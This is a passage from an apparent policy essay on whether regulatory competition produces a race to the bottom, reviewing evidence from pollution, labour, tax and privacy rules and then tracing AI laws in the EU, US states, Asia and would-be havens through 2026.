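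| Learning | Countries where a rule has worked | Results, such as fewer accidents |
| Coercion | Countries or organisations it depends on | Loans, aid or conditions in trade agreements |
| Imitation | Countries it sees as peers or models | Shared region, language or history |

For each country and year, researchers calculate a weighted average of other countries' rules, giving the most weight to the countries that should matter most under the explanation they are testing. They then check whether the country's own rules follow that average, after accounting for factors such as income and democracy.

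Suppose Country P competes mostly with Country A, which gets a weight of 0.7, and a little with Country B, which gets 0.3. If A's labour rights score falls from 30 to 20 and B's stays at 30, the weighted average falls by 7 points. Davies and Vadlamannati estimated that a country lowers its own score by 0.41 points for each point the average falls, so P's score would fall by about 3 points.

This method often fails to separate competition, learning and imitation because all three can occur between the same countries. Brazil and Argentina, for example, are neighbours, trading partners and rivals for investment. If Brazil adopts an Argentine rule, researchers may be unable to tell which of the three was the cause.

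Governments may also react to the same event. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many started work on AI rules at about the same time, which could look as if they were following one another. Researchers can remove such shared shocks by comparing countries only within the same year, but this can reverse the result. When Davies and Vadlamannati did so, their estimate changed from 0.41 to about −5.8, which would mean that countries greatly improve their standards when others cut theirs.

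They argue that the method itself produces this reversal. Each country's average excludes its own score, so in any given year a country with strong rights tends to have a lower average than one with weak rights. They therefore used a steady time trend instead. Their explanation is reasonable, but their result then depends on the assumption that no sudden worldwide event affected labour rights.

The direction in which countries change their rules is better evidence. In a race to the bottom, a country would loosen its rules when its competitors are laxer but would not tighten them when its competitors are stricter. Learning and imitation would not be expected to produce this asymmetry.

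### Pollution rules in American states

American states are useful for testing whether competition weakens regulation because they enforce many of the same federal pollution laws and compete for the same companies. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) examines how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly followed the states they competed with for investment, but towards stricter as well as looser enforcement, so Konisky found little support for a race to the bottom.

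Other early studies disagreed with one another. Neal Woods found that states followed laxer competitors but not stricter ones in enforcing mining rules, as Konisky recounts in a conference paper from the same year, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found the opposite pattern in what industries spent on pollution control. But their separate paper on this spending from 1977 to 1994, *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002), found that California had at best a minor influence.

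More recent work supports the pessimists. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, examines 35 years of state enforcement of mining and air pollution rules and finds the lopsided pattern in both. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The study is better evidence than Konisky's earlier result because it covers more than twice as many years, but it leaves out water and hazardous waste.

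Many US states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

The states in these studies competed on enforcement even though federal law set the same minimum for all of them. An AI treaty that set a common minimum but did not cover enforcement could have the same weakness.

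### Labour rights

The evidence of a race to the bottom is weaker for labour rights. Davies and Vadlamannati studied 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, using an index of 37 kinds of violations of workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike. They gave more weight to large economies, on the theory that governments competing for investment watch those most closely. When standards elsewhere fell by one standard deviation, a country's own standards fell by 3.8 percent.

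Governments seemed to compete mainly through enforcement. The same fall elsewhere reduced the score for labour practices by 3 percent, but the effect on labour laws was not statistically significant. Competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already low, where the overall score fell by 5.1 percent. In countries with higher standards, only practices worsened, by 0.8 percent. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), used 135 countries and reached similar conclusions.

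Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, argue that such findings depend on five choices that researchers make:

- They should look separately at years when competitors' standards are falling, because a race to the bottom concerns only those.
- They should compare fairly specific products. Some earlier work grouped countries that export wood products with countries that export steel.
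- They should count how much each competitor exports, since China affects Cambodia more than Cambodia affects China.
- They should allow for some countries being more exposed to trade than others. South Korea has more reason to worry about foreign competitors than North Korea does.
- They should account for influence in both directions, since a country's rules may also affect its competitors' rules.

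Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no race to the bottom in labour practices among 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 or among 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. The estimated effects were close to zero, and the one for the later period was in the opposite direction from what a race to the bottom would produce. They also tested for regulatory chill, in which competition discourages governments from raising standards, and found no evidence of it.

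Their study is the better test of competition between exporters, but it does not fully contradict the earlier one. Davies and Vadlamannati were interested in competition for investment, and a country may lose a factory to a rival that exports quite different products. Neither study has data on which countries a company considered before choosing a location, which would be the most direct evidence.

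### Exporters and their customers

Greenhill and colleagues studied whether countries adopt the labour standards of the countries that buy their exports. They used data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and gave the most weight to each country's largest customers. When the customers' average score for labour laws was one point higher, the exporter's own score was about 0.3 points higher three years later. How much a country traded overall made no significant difference.

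The effect on labour practices was less than half as large as the effect on labour laws, and statistically significant only after three years. Greenhill and colleagues suggest governments find it politically easier to pass a law than to enforce it. They also found that countries in trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions tended to have stronger labour laws, but not better practices.

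Greenhill and colleagues acknowledge that these statistics cannot show whether exporters raised their standards towards those of strict customers or lowered them towards those of lax ones. They argue, plausibly, that a government is unlikely to weaken its written laws to match a lax customer's, but it might well stop enforcing them. Average labour standards in developing countries fell slightly over the period, so strict customers at most slowed the decline.

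The evidence on cars is stronger. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, graded the exhaust limits of up to 147 developing countries from 0 to 4, according to which generation of EU standards they matched. They combined each country's exports of cars and car parts with the strictness of the limits in the countries that bought them into one measure. A one-standard-deviation increase in that measure raised the odds of having a limit one grade stricter by 90 percent. This would raise a 50 percent chance of having the stricter limit to about 66 percent.

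The link also held when Perkins and Neumayer followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008, which makes it less likely that some lasting difference between countries explains it. Countries with more foreign investment in their car industries also had stricter limits in 2008, but this link disappeared in the analysis over time, perhaps because the investment data had many gaps.

Carmakers do not sell their cleanest cars everywhere, because cleaner cars cost more to build and often need better fuel. A company that sold them in a country with weak emissions limits could lose customers to cheaper rivals. Perkins and Neumayer argue that this gives exporters a reason to lobby for stricter limits at home.

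Ito and colleagues measured how far a change in one country carries over to another that does not change its law. In 2009, Japan began offering buyers of fuel-efficient cars a subsidy of roughly 700 to 1,500 dollars. The researchers compared cars that Japanese companies sold in both the United States and Japan with cars that they sold in the United States but not in Japan. Both groups had been improving at the same rate before the subsidy.

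The subsidy improved fuel economy by 25.2 percent in Japan and by 8.65 percent among the affected models in the United States, so about a third of the improvement carried over. Even so, most of the reduction in carbon dioxide occurred in the United States, where people drive more, and the total reduction was four to five times as large as the reduction in Japan alone.

This is the clearest causal evidence that one country's product rules can change products elsewhere. It also shows that companies may adopt only part of a foreign standard.

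### Privacy law after the GDPR

Supporters of the Brussels effect often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, counted 76 countries with data privacy laws in 2011, 120 in 2017 and 162 in 2023. Both periods averaged about seven new countries a year, so the GDPR does not seem to have made privacy laws spread faster. It probably had more influence on their content. Brazil's 2018 law, for example, closely resembles the GDPR. The EU may also have influenced earlier laws, since it had adopted common privacy rules in 1995.

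The EU gives other governments a reason to follow its rules, because companies can send personal data freely from Europe to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. Japan won this status in January 2019 after it adopted additional safeguards for data from Europe, but Japanese residents did not get the same extra protection for their own data.

Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. Facebook instead moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which kept those users outside the GDPR. Both companies sold online services, so the technology alone did not determine whether a European rule spread.

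A study of privacy laws would have trouble separating governments' reasons for adopting them. A government that passes a law like the GDPR may want access to European data, admire the European model or be responding to its own companies. Japan is an unusually clear case because its safeguards cover only the data the EU cared about.

### Tax competition and the global minimum tax

Corporate tax is the clearest example of governments undercutting each other. The average corporate rate among the countries the OECD tracks fell from about 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in 2021. Davies and Vadlamannati cite research that found some evidence that developed countries lowered their rates when others did, and a study that found Latin American and African countries competing through temporary tax exemptions. Governments did not lose as much revenue as the lower rates suggest, partly because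 many also reduced deductions.

In October 2021, more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for companies with worldwide revenue of at least 750 million euros a year. The first countries applied it in 2024. If a developer based in S earns a profit of 1 billion dollars in P, which taxes it at 5 percent, P collects 50 million dollars. Under the minimum tax, and ignoring some deductions, S can collect the remaining 100 million. The developer no longer saves anything by booking its profits in P, so P has reason to charge 15 percent itself and keep the money.

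Several low-tax countries raised their own taxes to meet the 15 percent global minimum. Ireland added a top-up tax to bring large companies from 12.5 to 15 percent. In 2025, Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent, and the United Arab Emirates adopted a 15 percent minimum for large multinationals. But average corporate tax rates had largely stopped falling by 2021, so the minimum tax is not the only reason the decline ended. In January 2026, governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the rules that let other countries collect the difference when a company is taxed below the minimum, although low-tax countries can still charge their own top-up taxes.

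Governments can still compete in other ways. The minimum tax treats some tax credits that a government pays out in cash more favourably than ordinary tax cuts, so a country can charge 15 percent and return part of the money. But other countries could challenge a credit for selected manufacturers as a subsidy more easily than they could challenge a low rate for everyone.

The minimum tax works without a permissive country's consent because a strict country can collect the tax that the permissive one does not. The strict country cannot make up for a missing safety test in the same way, because it can test only the models that developers sell in its own market. Bagwell and Staiger's tariff adjustment would not make up for the missing test either, since it restores only lost trade.

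### What predicts the direction?

Strict rules seem to spread most easily when they concern the product itself. Greenhill and colleagues explain that officials can inspect a product at the border but would have to visit a factory abroad to check how workers made it. Rules about the product are also easier to defend under trade law, although *US – Shrimp* left room for some rules about production.

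Perkins and Neumayer also think that a race to the bottom is more plausible for rules about production. But stricter production rules can still spread. Greenhill and colleagues cite research on ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, which found that companies adopted it more often in countries whose export customers had adopted it widely.

Some AI rules, like exhaust limits, apply to the finished product. S can test whether a model helps users break into computers, wherever the developer trained it. Other rules apply to production, such as a duty to protect the model from theft during training or to pay authors for the books in the training data. S could learn little about compliance with these rules by testing the finished model. A developer could escape them by training in P, so governments are more likely to undercut each other on them.

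Market size matters because a safety test costs the same however many customers use the model. Suppose country S requires a test that costs 40 million dollars and country P requires none. A developer that expects to earn 300 million from its model in S will pay for the test, and customers in P will then get a tested model too. A developer that expects to earn 20 million in S will probably skip that market and sell an untested model elsewhere. S's rule could therefore make the largest developers' models safer worldwide but have little effect on those of small developers.

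Customers in P might not get every protection, though. If the test showed that the model needed a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks, a developer selling through an online interface could turn the filter on only for users in S. The developer would be more likely to use the same safeguards everywhere if it had to build them into the model during training, because using different safeguards would then require training two versions.

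Evidence on industry mobility is less consistent. The pollution studies suggest that lax rules matter more to industries that can move easily. But Konisky found no clear evidence that American states with more mobile industries were more likely to loosen enforcement, and only modest evidence that states with small economies responded more to their competitors. A small country might therefore be more tempted than a large one to become a regulatory haven, even if few developers would move there.

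A developer's ability to move also matters less when a rule applies to every model sold in a country, wherever it was made. A developer that moves from S to P must still pass S's test to sell in S, so it saves nothing on those sales, though it does escape S's rules on training. P therefore has more to gain from relaxing its training rules than from waiving tests for models that developers mostly export to S.

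## Have AI rules become looser or stricter?

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted which parts of the EU's proposed AI Act would spread abroad. They thought a Brussels effect was most likely among large American companies selling systems that the Act classed as high-risk. They estimated that such systems made up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

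Like Bradford, they reasoned from the cost of making two versions of a product, which is high when a rule changes something early in development. They thought this cost would matter for medical devices, some worker-management software and some legal technology, but less for credit scoring and government systems, where companies already build for one region at a time.

They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially those that trade heavily with the EU. China seemed more likely to do so than the United States, because it had borrowed from European laws before. They did not expect American or Chinese rules to spread as widely.

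Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold were more sceptical when they wrote in 2025. They describe regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government decides whether to pursue the evaders, and companies may finally leave the market. Each country can therefore end up with no rules, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. When many countries play at once, the world can end up in one of four states:

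| Outcome | What happens | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries regulate differently and tolerate some evasion | Strict consumer rules in the EU beside looser American ones |
| International harmonisation | Governments agree on common rules | Merger reviews by competition authorities |
| Brussels effect | Companies adopt one large market's strict rules everywhere | Apple's switch to USB-C |
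| Global fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on data and foreign AI |

They expected fragmentation, softened by cooperation between allies, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. In a related article, *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments must trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, and that this trade-off may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs.

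### The EU's second thoughts

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it two years later, before its heaviest duties applied. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). They took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, lists 11 changes, including these:

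| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products, such as toys | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Fake intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
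| The Commission's AI Office | Narrower enforcement powers | New powers to demand information, evaluate systems and impose fines |

The EU's official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says this made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The record supports that. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that they had published only one standard by that update, on quality management.

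The EU also narrowed the Act, which late standards do not explain. A system is now a safety component only if its purpose is to protect people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. This probably excludes software that decides where an empty lift should wait, but still covers software that stops the doors closing on a passenger. The EU says the old definition risked covering too many harmless systems. It also removed the overlap between the Act and a separate safety law for machinery.

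Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description of the new deadlines is fair, since they leave the duties almost unchanged. But employers' hiring software will run for 16 more months without the checks the EU had promised applicants, and the EU could postpone the duties again.

Developers of general-purpose models have had no such relief. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The most powerful models must undergo evaluations, and their developers must report serious incidents. A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

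The new enforcement powers include daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. A company with annual turnover of 36.5 billion euros could owe up to 5 million euros for each day a breach continued.

The EU's AI rules are looser than it planned in 2024 but stricter in practice than ever before. Because of the delay, companies do not have to build compliant high-risk systems for Europe until the end of 2027, so nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction.

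Early evidence from general-purpose models is hard to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. As predicted, the signatories publish safety policies that cover their models worldwide. But several of them had published such policies before the code existed, so the EU may have mostly confirmed an existing practice.

### Who copied the EU?

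Several countries have passed AI laws since 2024, and they borrowed very different amounts from Europe:

| Country | In force | Similar to the EU Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses and very large models | No list of banned uses, and very low fines |
| Japan | 2025 | Little | No penalties |
| Vietnam | March 2026 | Risk levels, checks on high-risk systems, prohibited practices | Much of the detail left to the government |
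| Kazakhstan | January 2026 | Risk levels, and bans on practices such as social scoring | Less detailed duties |

Among large AI producers, South Korea has the law closest to a European-style regime. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and operators of high-impact systems, such as those used in health care or lending, must manage risks and provide human oversight. Developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations have additional safety duties. The law also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

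South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with 10 billion dollars of revenue could be fined up to 700 million dollars for using a banned practice. The Korean fine alone would not deter a large developer, but Korean companies may comply anyway because a public finding against them could lose them customers.

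Japan took the opposite course. Its 2025 law promotes AI research and use, asks companies to cooperate with the government, and lets officials investigate problems and offer guidance. The government said it wanted to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Japan therefore fits the definition of a permissive AI regime fairly well, and its stated aim brings it close to being a haven. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and product safety, still apply.

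The evidence for Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about trade partners is mixed. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam all have free trade agreements with the EU, yet one partly copied the Act, one copied it more closely and one wrote something quite different. Trade with Europe may give a government a reason to copy European rules, but it does not determine whether the government will.

China has not copied the Act's structure. Since 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register many of their services and undergo security assessments, which also cover political content. Foreign developers mostly stay out of the Chinese market, the clearest case of the fragmentation that Lancieri and colleagues expected.

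Some governments have not passed a general AI law. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament was suspended in early 2025, and Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, thought it unlikely to return in the same form. Britain has no general AI law either. Neither government repealed protections it already had, so a search for repeals would miss both cases.

### Washington against the states

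The United States has no federal law that sets general safety duties for AI developers. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Lancieri and colleagues see the order that replaced it as an invitation to companies looking for lighter rules. State governments filled part of the gap, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to stop them.

In 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, the ban would have replaced almost all state laws aimed specifically at AI with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and federal agencies to consider withholding some funds from the states that passed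 them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states could keep enforcing theirs.

Some US states have continued to regulate AI, but with narrower laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reports that lawmakers gave up broader plans, including efforts to hold developers responsible for bias, after governors objected to the burden on industry. They turned to subjects such as chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes.

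In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on private companies' AI, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The state delayed the law and then repealed it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that a federal proposal still singled out the law in July 2026, after the repeal.

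California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a lighter one in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law three months later and revised it to follow California's approach more closely. Illinois legislators then passed their own bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

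This sequence looks more like the California effect than a race to the bottom. American states should be unusually prone to such a race, since a company can move from California to Texas without losing access to Californian customers or needing visas for its staff. But the rule that survived came from the state with the largest market. Colorado, with about 6 million people, had much less power to make companies accept its terms. Its size may not have been decisive, though, because its law also differed from California's in content and local employers disliked it.

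In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The ban would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

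The Institute for Law & AI opposed that draft as written but thought a version with a narrower ban and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. In July, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and independent assessments for companies that spend heavily on AI research. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, prefers it to a patchwork of fifty state laws.

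The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described Congress as stalled in September. If the bill passed, it would partly confirm Siegmann and Anderljung's passing suggestion that Californian AI rules might shape federal ones. Whether it made the rules stricter would depend on enforcement. A federal duty would cover developers in all fifty states, but if federal officials failed to enforce it, California could no longer step in with a similar rule of its own.

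### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments, which companies made when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

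The accord is a surprising step for an administration that has spent two years attacking AI rules, and it covers most of the leading American developers. But its commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them breaks no law, and it does not bind developers that did not sign. Its value will depend on what the auditors may inspect and whether they can publish their findings. The accord contains nothing that a trade panel could enforce for another country trying to restrain American developers.

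### Places that advertise light rules

El Salvador comes closest to openly offering itself as an AI haven. In February 2025 it passed a law to promote AI, which its supporters advertised as protecting developers of open models from liability when others misuse those models. A 2023 law exempts qualifying technology companies from income tax for 15 years.

The best-known company to arrive since then is Elon Musk's xAI, which agreed in December 2025 to provide its chatbot to more than a million pupils in El Salvador's public schools. The deal was a sale to the government and did not require xAI to move any research or training to El Salvador. No leading developer is known to have moved its training there.

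El Salvador's electricity supply helps explain why. The country uses roughly one gigawatt at its peak, while the data centre campus that OpenAI and its partners planned in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1.2 gigawatts. An exemption from liability is of little use to a developer that cannot power its computers. El Salvador has done better with cryptocurrency, a business that depends more on licensing than on electricity. Tether, which issues the largest dollar-linked cryptocurrency, announced in January 2025 that it would move its headquarters there.

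Gulf governments have the electricity and the money. They also offer an unusual legal arrangement, the data embassy, which is a data centre in one country that operates partly under another country's law. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers keep their data in Bahraini data centres under their home country's law. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would go further, with different arrangements for foreign governments, data centre operators and cloud customers.

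These schemes differ from ordinary havens because a hospital in Country S that stored its records in a data embassy would gain cheap computing but remain subject to S's privacy law. The risk is that a developer might arrange to operate under P's law inside a Gulf data centre, combining P's exemptions with computing power that P could never supply. Whether it could do so would depend on which foreign countries the host government accepted.

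OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Abu Dhabi offered energy, land and investors, which probably mattered more than light AI rules, since the United States, where OpenAI already operates, has few of its own. The project also needed American permission to export the chips. When the US government approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, it required the buyers to meet security and reporting standards. A country that depends on imported chips may therefore have to accept the supplier's rules, even if it has none itself.

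Smaller zones have attracted smaller companies. Since 2024, Utah has let businesses apply for temporary relief from state rules that obstruct an AI product. Doctronic, a health company, used this relief to start renewing prescriptions with AI in early 2026, but only for patients in Utah. Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras that lets companies choose among regulatory systems, has drawn biotechnology ventures but no major AI developer. In 2022, Honduras abolished the law behind such zones, so investors there could lose their exemptions.

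### Why developers are where they are

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that AI companies would use the methods of offshore finance. In his example, a firm that wants to influence an election runs a model through a Bermudan holding company, in a data centre in Brazil, with data bought in a country with weak privacy law. He also compared such firms to shipowners who register their vessels in Panama or Liberia. Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, similarly argues in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer restrictions. He does not name a developer that has done so.

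Strict rules do not appear to have kept the largest AI developers out of Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have opened offices in London, Dublin and Zurich, where they can hire researchers and serve European customers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI opened its Dublin office that year.

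Computing power is also concentrated for reasons that have little to do with AI law. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample and China about 15 percent. The sample covers only a minority of the world's AI computers, but that cannot explain so large a gap. China has some of the strictest AI rules and still comes second because it has cheap electricity, large companies and government support.

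The rules that affect where developers build are mostly about construction and electricity. Dublin's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres because the network was full. xAI put its main training site in Memphis, Tennessee, where it found an empty factory. It ran gas turbines there before it had air pollution permits, saying that temporary turbines did not need them. A country that wanted to attract developers would probably achieve more by approving a power plant quickly than by abolishing a safety test.

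Costs suggest the same thing. Suppose a developer plans a data centre that would cost 2 billion dollars a year to build and run, and expects to save 40 million a year by moving it to P to escape S's safety test. If P's electricity raised the centre's total cost by 1 percent, the developer would lose 20 million of that saving. At 2 percent, it would lose all of it. Heavy liability would change the calculation, because a single lawsuit could cost more than decades of tests.

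None of this refutes Nussbaum, who was mainly worried about small operators with little reputation to lose. A study of well-known developers would not detect them. Such operators may already exist. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to create fake nude pictures, and the defendants included companies and individuals in several countries. Operators like these can run a small model on rented computers and have good reason to hide their location.

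Developers have more often responded to strict rules by withholding a product than by moving elsewhere. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023, after the privacy regulator objected, and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Apple kept its main AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, citing EU competition law. In 2024, Meta declined to release some of its models in the EU because it found the rules unpredictable.

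Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delays because doing so puts pressure on governments. But Meta gave up users in a large market, so its complaint was not just a way to apply pressure. All three cases concerned privacy or competition law, not the AI Act. They also show two outcomes in Lancieri and colleagues' model, since OpenAI adapted its service to stay in Italy and Meta withdrew a product while continuing to operate in Europe.

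### Rules that follow the buyer

Moving their offices would not have helped Meta, Apple and OpenAI, because the rules they disliked applied to serving Europeans. Similarly, when OpenAI opposed California's 2024 safety bill and warned that it might drive companies away, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help. The bill would cover companies doing business in California wherever they were headquartered, he said.

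Most of the new laws, including the EU's and South Korea's, work this way at least in part. New York's law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. China's 2023 rules explicitly cover services for the public in China and exclude research that a company has not released there.

S's rules on sale do not cover a powerful model that a developer in P uses only inside the company, for example to design chips or write software. A dishonest employee could still use the model to attack S's banks, or a foreign spy could steal it. California's 2025 law addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not bind developers outside California's jurisdiction.

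A country that wants to cover that gap needs rules on development, which are the ones companies can escape by moving. The June 2026 draft in Congress would have taken away American states' power to make these rules. A reasonable argument for that choice is that a single national rule on training removes any reason to move from one state to another. But it does nothing to stop companies from moving abroad, and it helps only if it is at least as strict as the state rules it replaces.

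The record so far fits the distinction fairly well. Governments have found it easier to impose rules on products and services than on training, and their development rules mostly require documents and reports. Trager and colleagues proposed requiring developers to get a licence before training a model, but no major country is known to do so. One reason may be that governments fear losing developers. Others are that officials know little about training and that many governments have no large developers to license.

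### Counting AI laws

AI regulation appears to be growing rapidly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21.3 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. American states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 the year before. Faveri and colleagues refer to a collection of more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations and another of more than 1,400 international standards, all related to AI.

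These figures measure legislative activity but are a poor guide to how strict the laws are. A count of laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence" gives the same weight to a law that funds a university institute and one that bans a product. Japan's law counts as much as the EU's. A law that repealed an AI rule could also raise the total, because it would probably contain the words too.

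A better measure would score each law on its duties, such as testing before release and incident reporting, and on its maximum fine, and would subtract points for delays and repeals. Researchers would then need to test whether scores rise more in countries that export AI to strict markets, as others did with exhaust limits. They would have few cases, because most of the national laws came into force after 2024, and the release of ChatGPT affected all of these countries, which would make any pattern harder to detect.

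The answer depends even more on the starting point. AI rules are clearly stricter in Europe, South Korea, Vietnam, China and California than in 2022, when almost no country had a law specifically about AI. In the EU, Colorado and Canada, they are looser than governments proposed in 2023 and 2024. In a race to the bottom in the strict sense, governments remove protections that are already working, but the law Colorado repealed had not yet taken effect. The pattern so far is closer to regulatory chill. European industry and governors' worries about business have contributed more to it than any foreign haven, and American tariff threats have added to the pressure on the EU.

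### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants to set a common minimum standard for AI without using trade law. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

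In one respect, the G20 is a better place than the WTO to agree on AI safety, because its members would not first have to decide whether a model is a good or a service. They include the United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea, which have most of the leading developers. Incident reporting would also cover harm that no importing country could stop at its border.

But G20 declarations are not binding and require consensus, so the text could end up no stricter than the most reluctant member wants. A country outside the group, such as El Salvador or the United Arab Emirates, would not be a party unless it chose to join. Britain also has not yet adopted an AI law of its own. A parliamentary committee asked for one in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI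 regulation* (December 2026).
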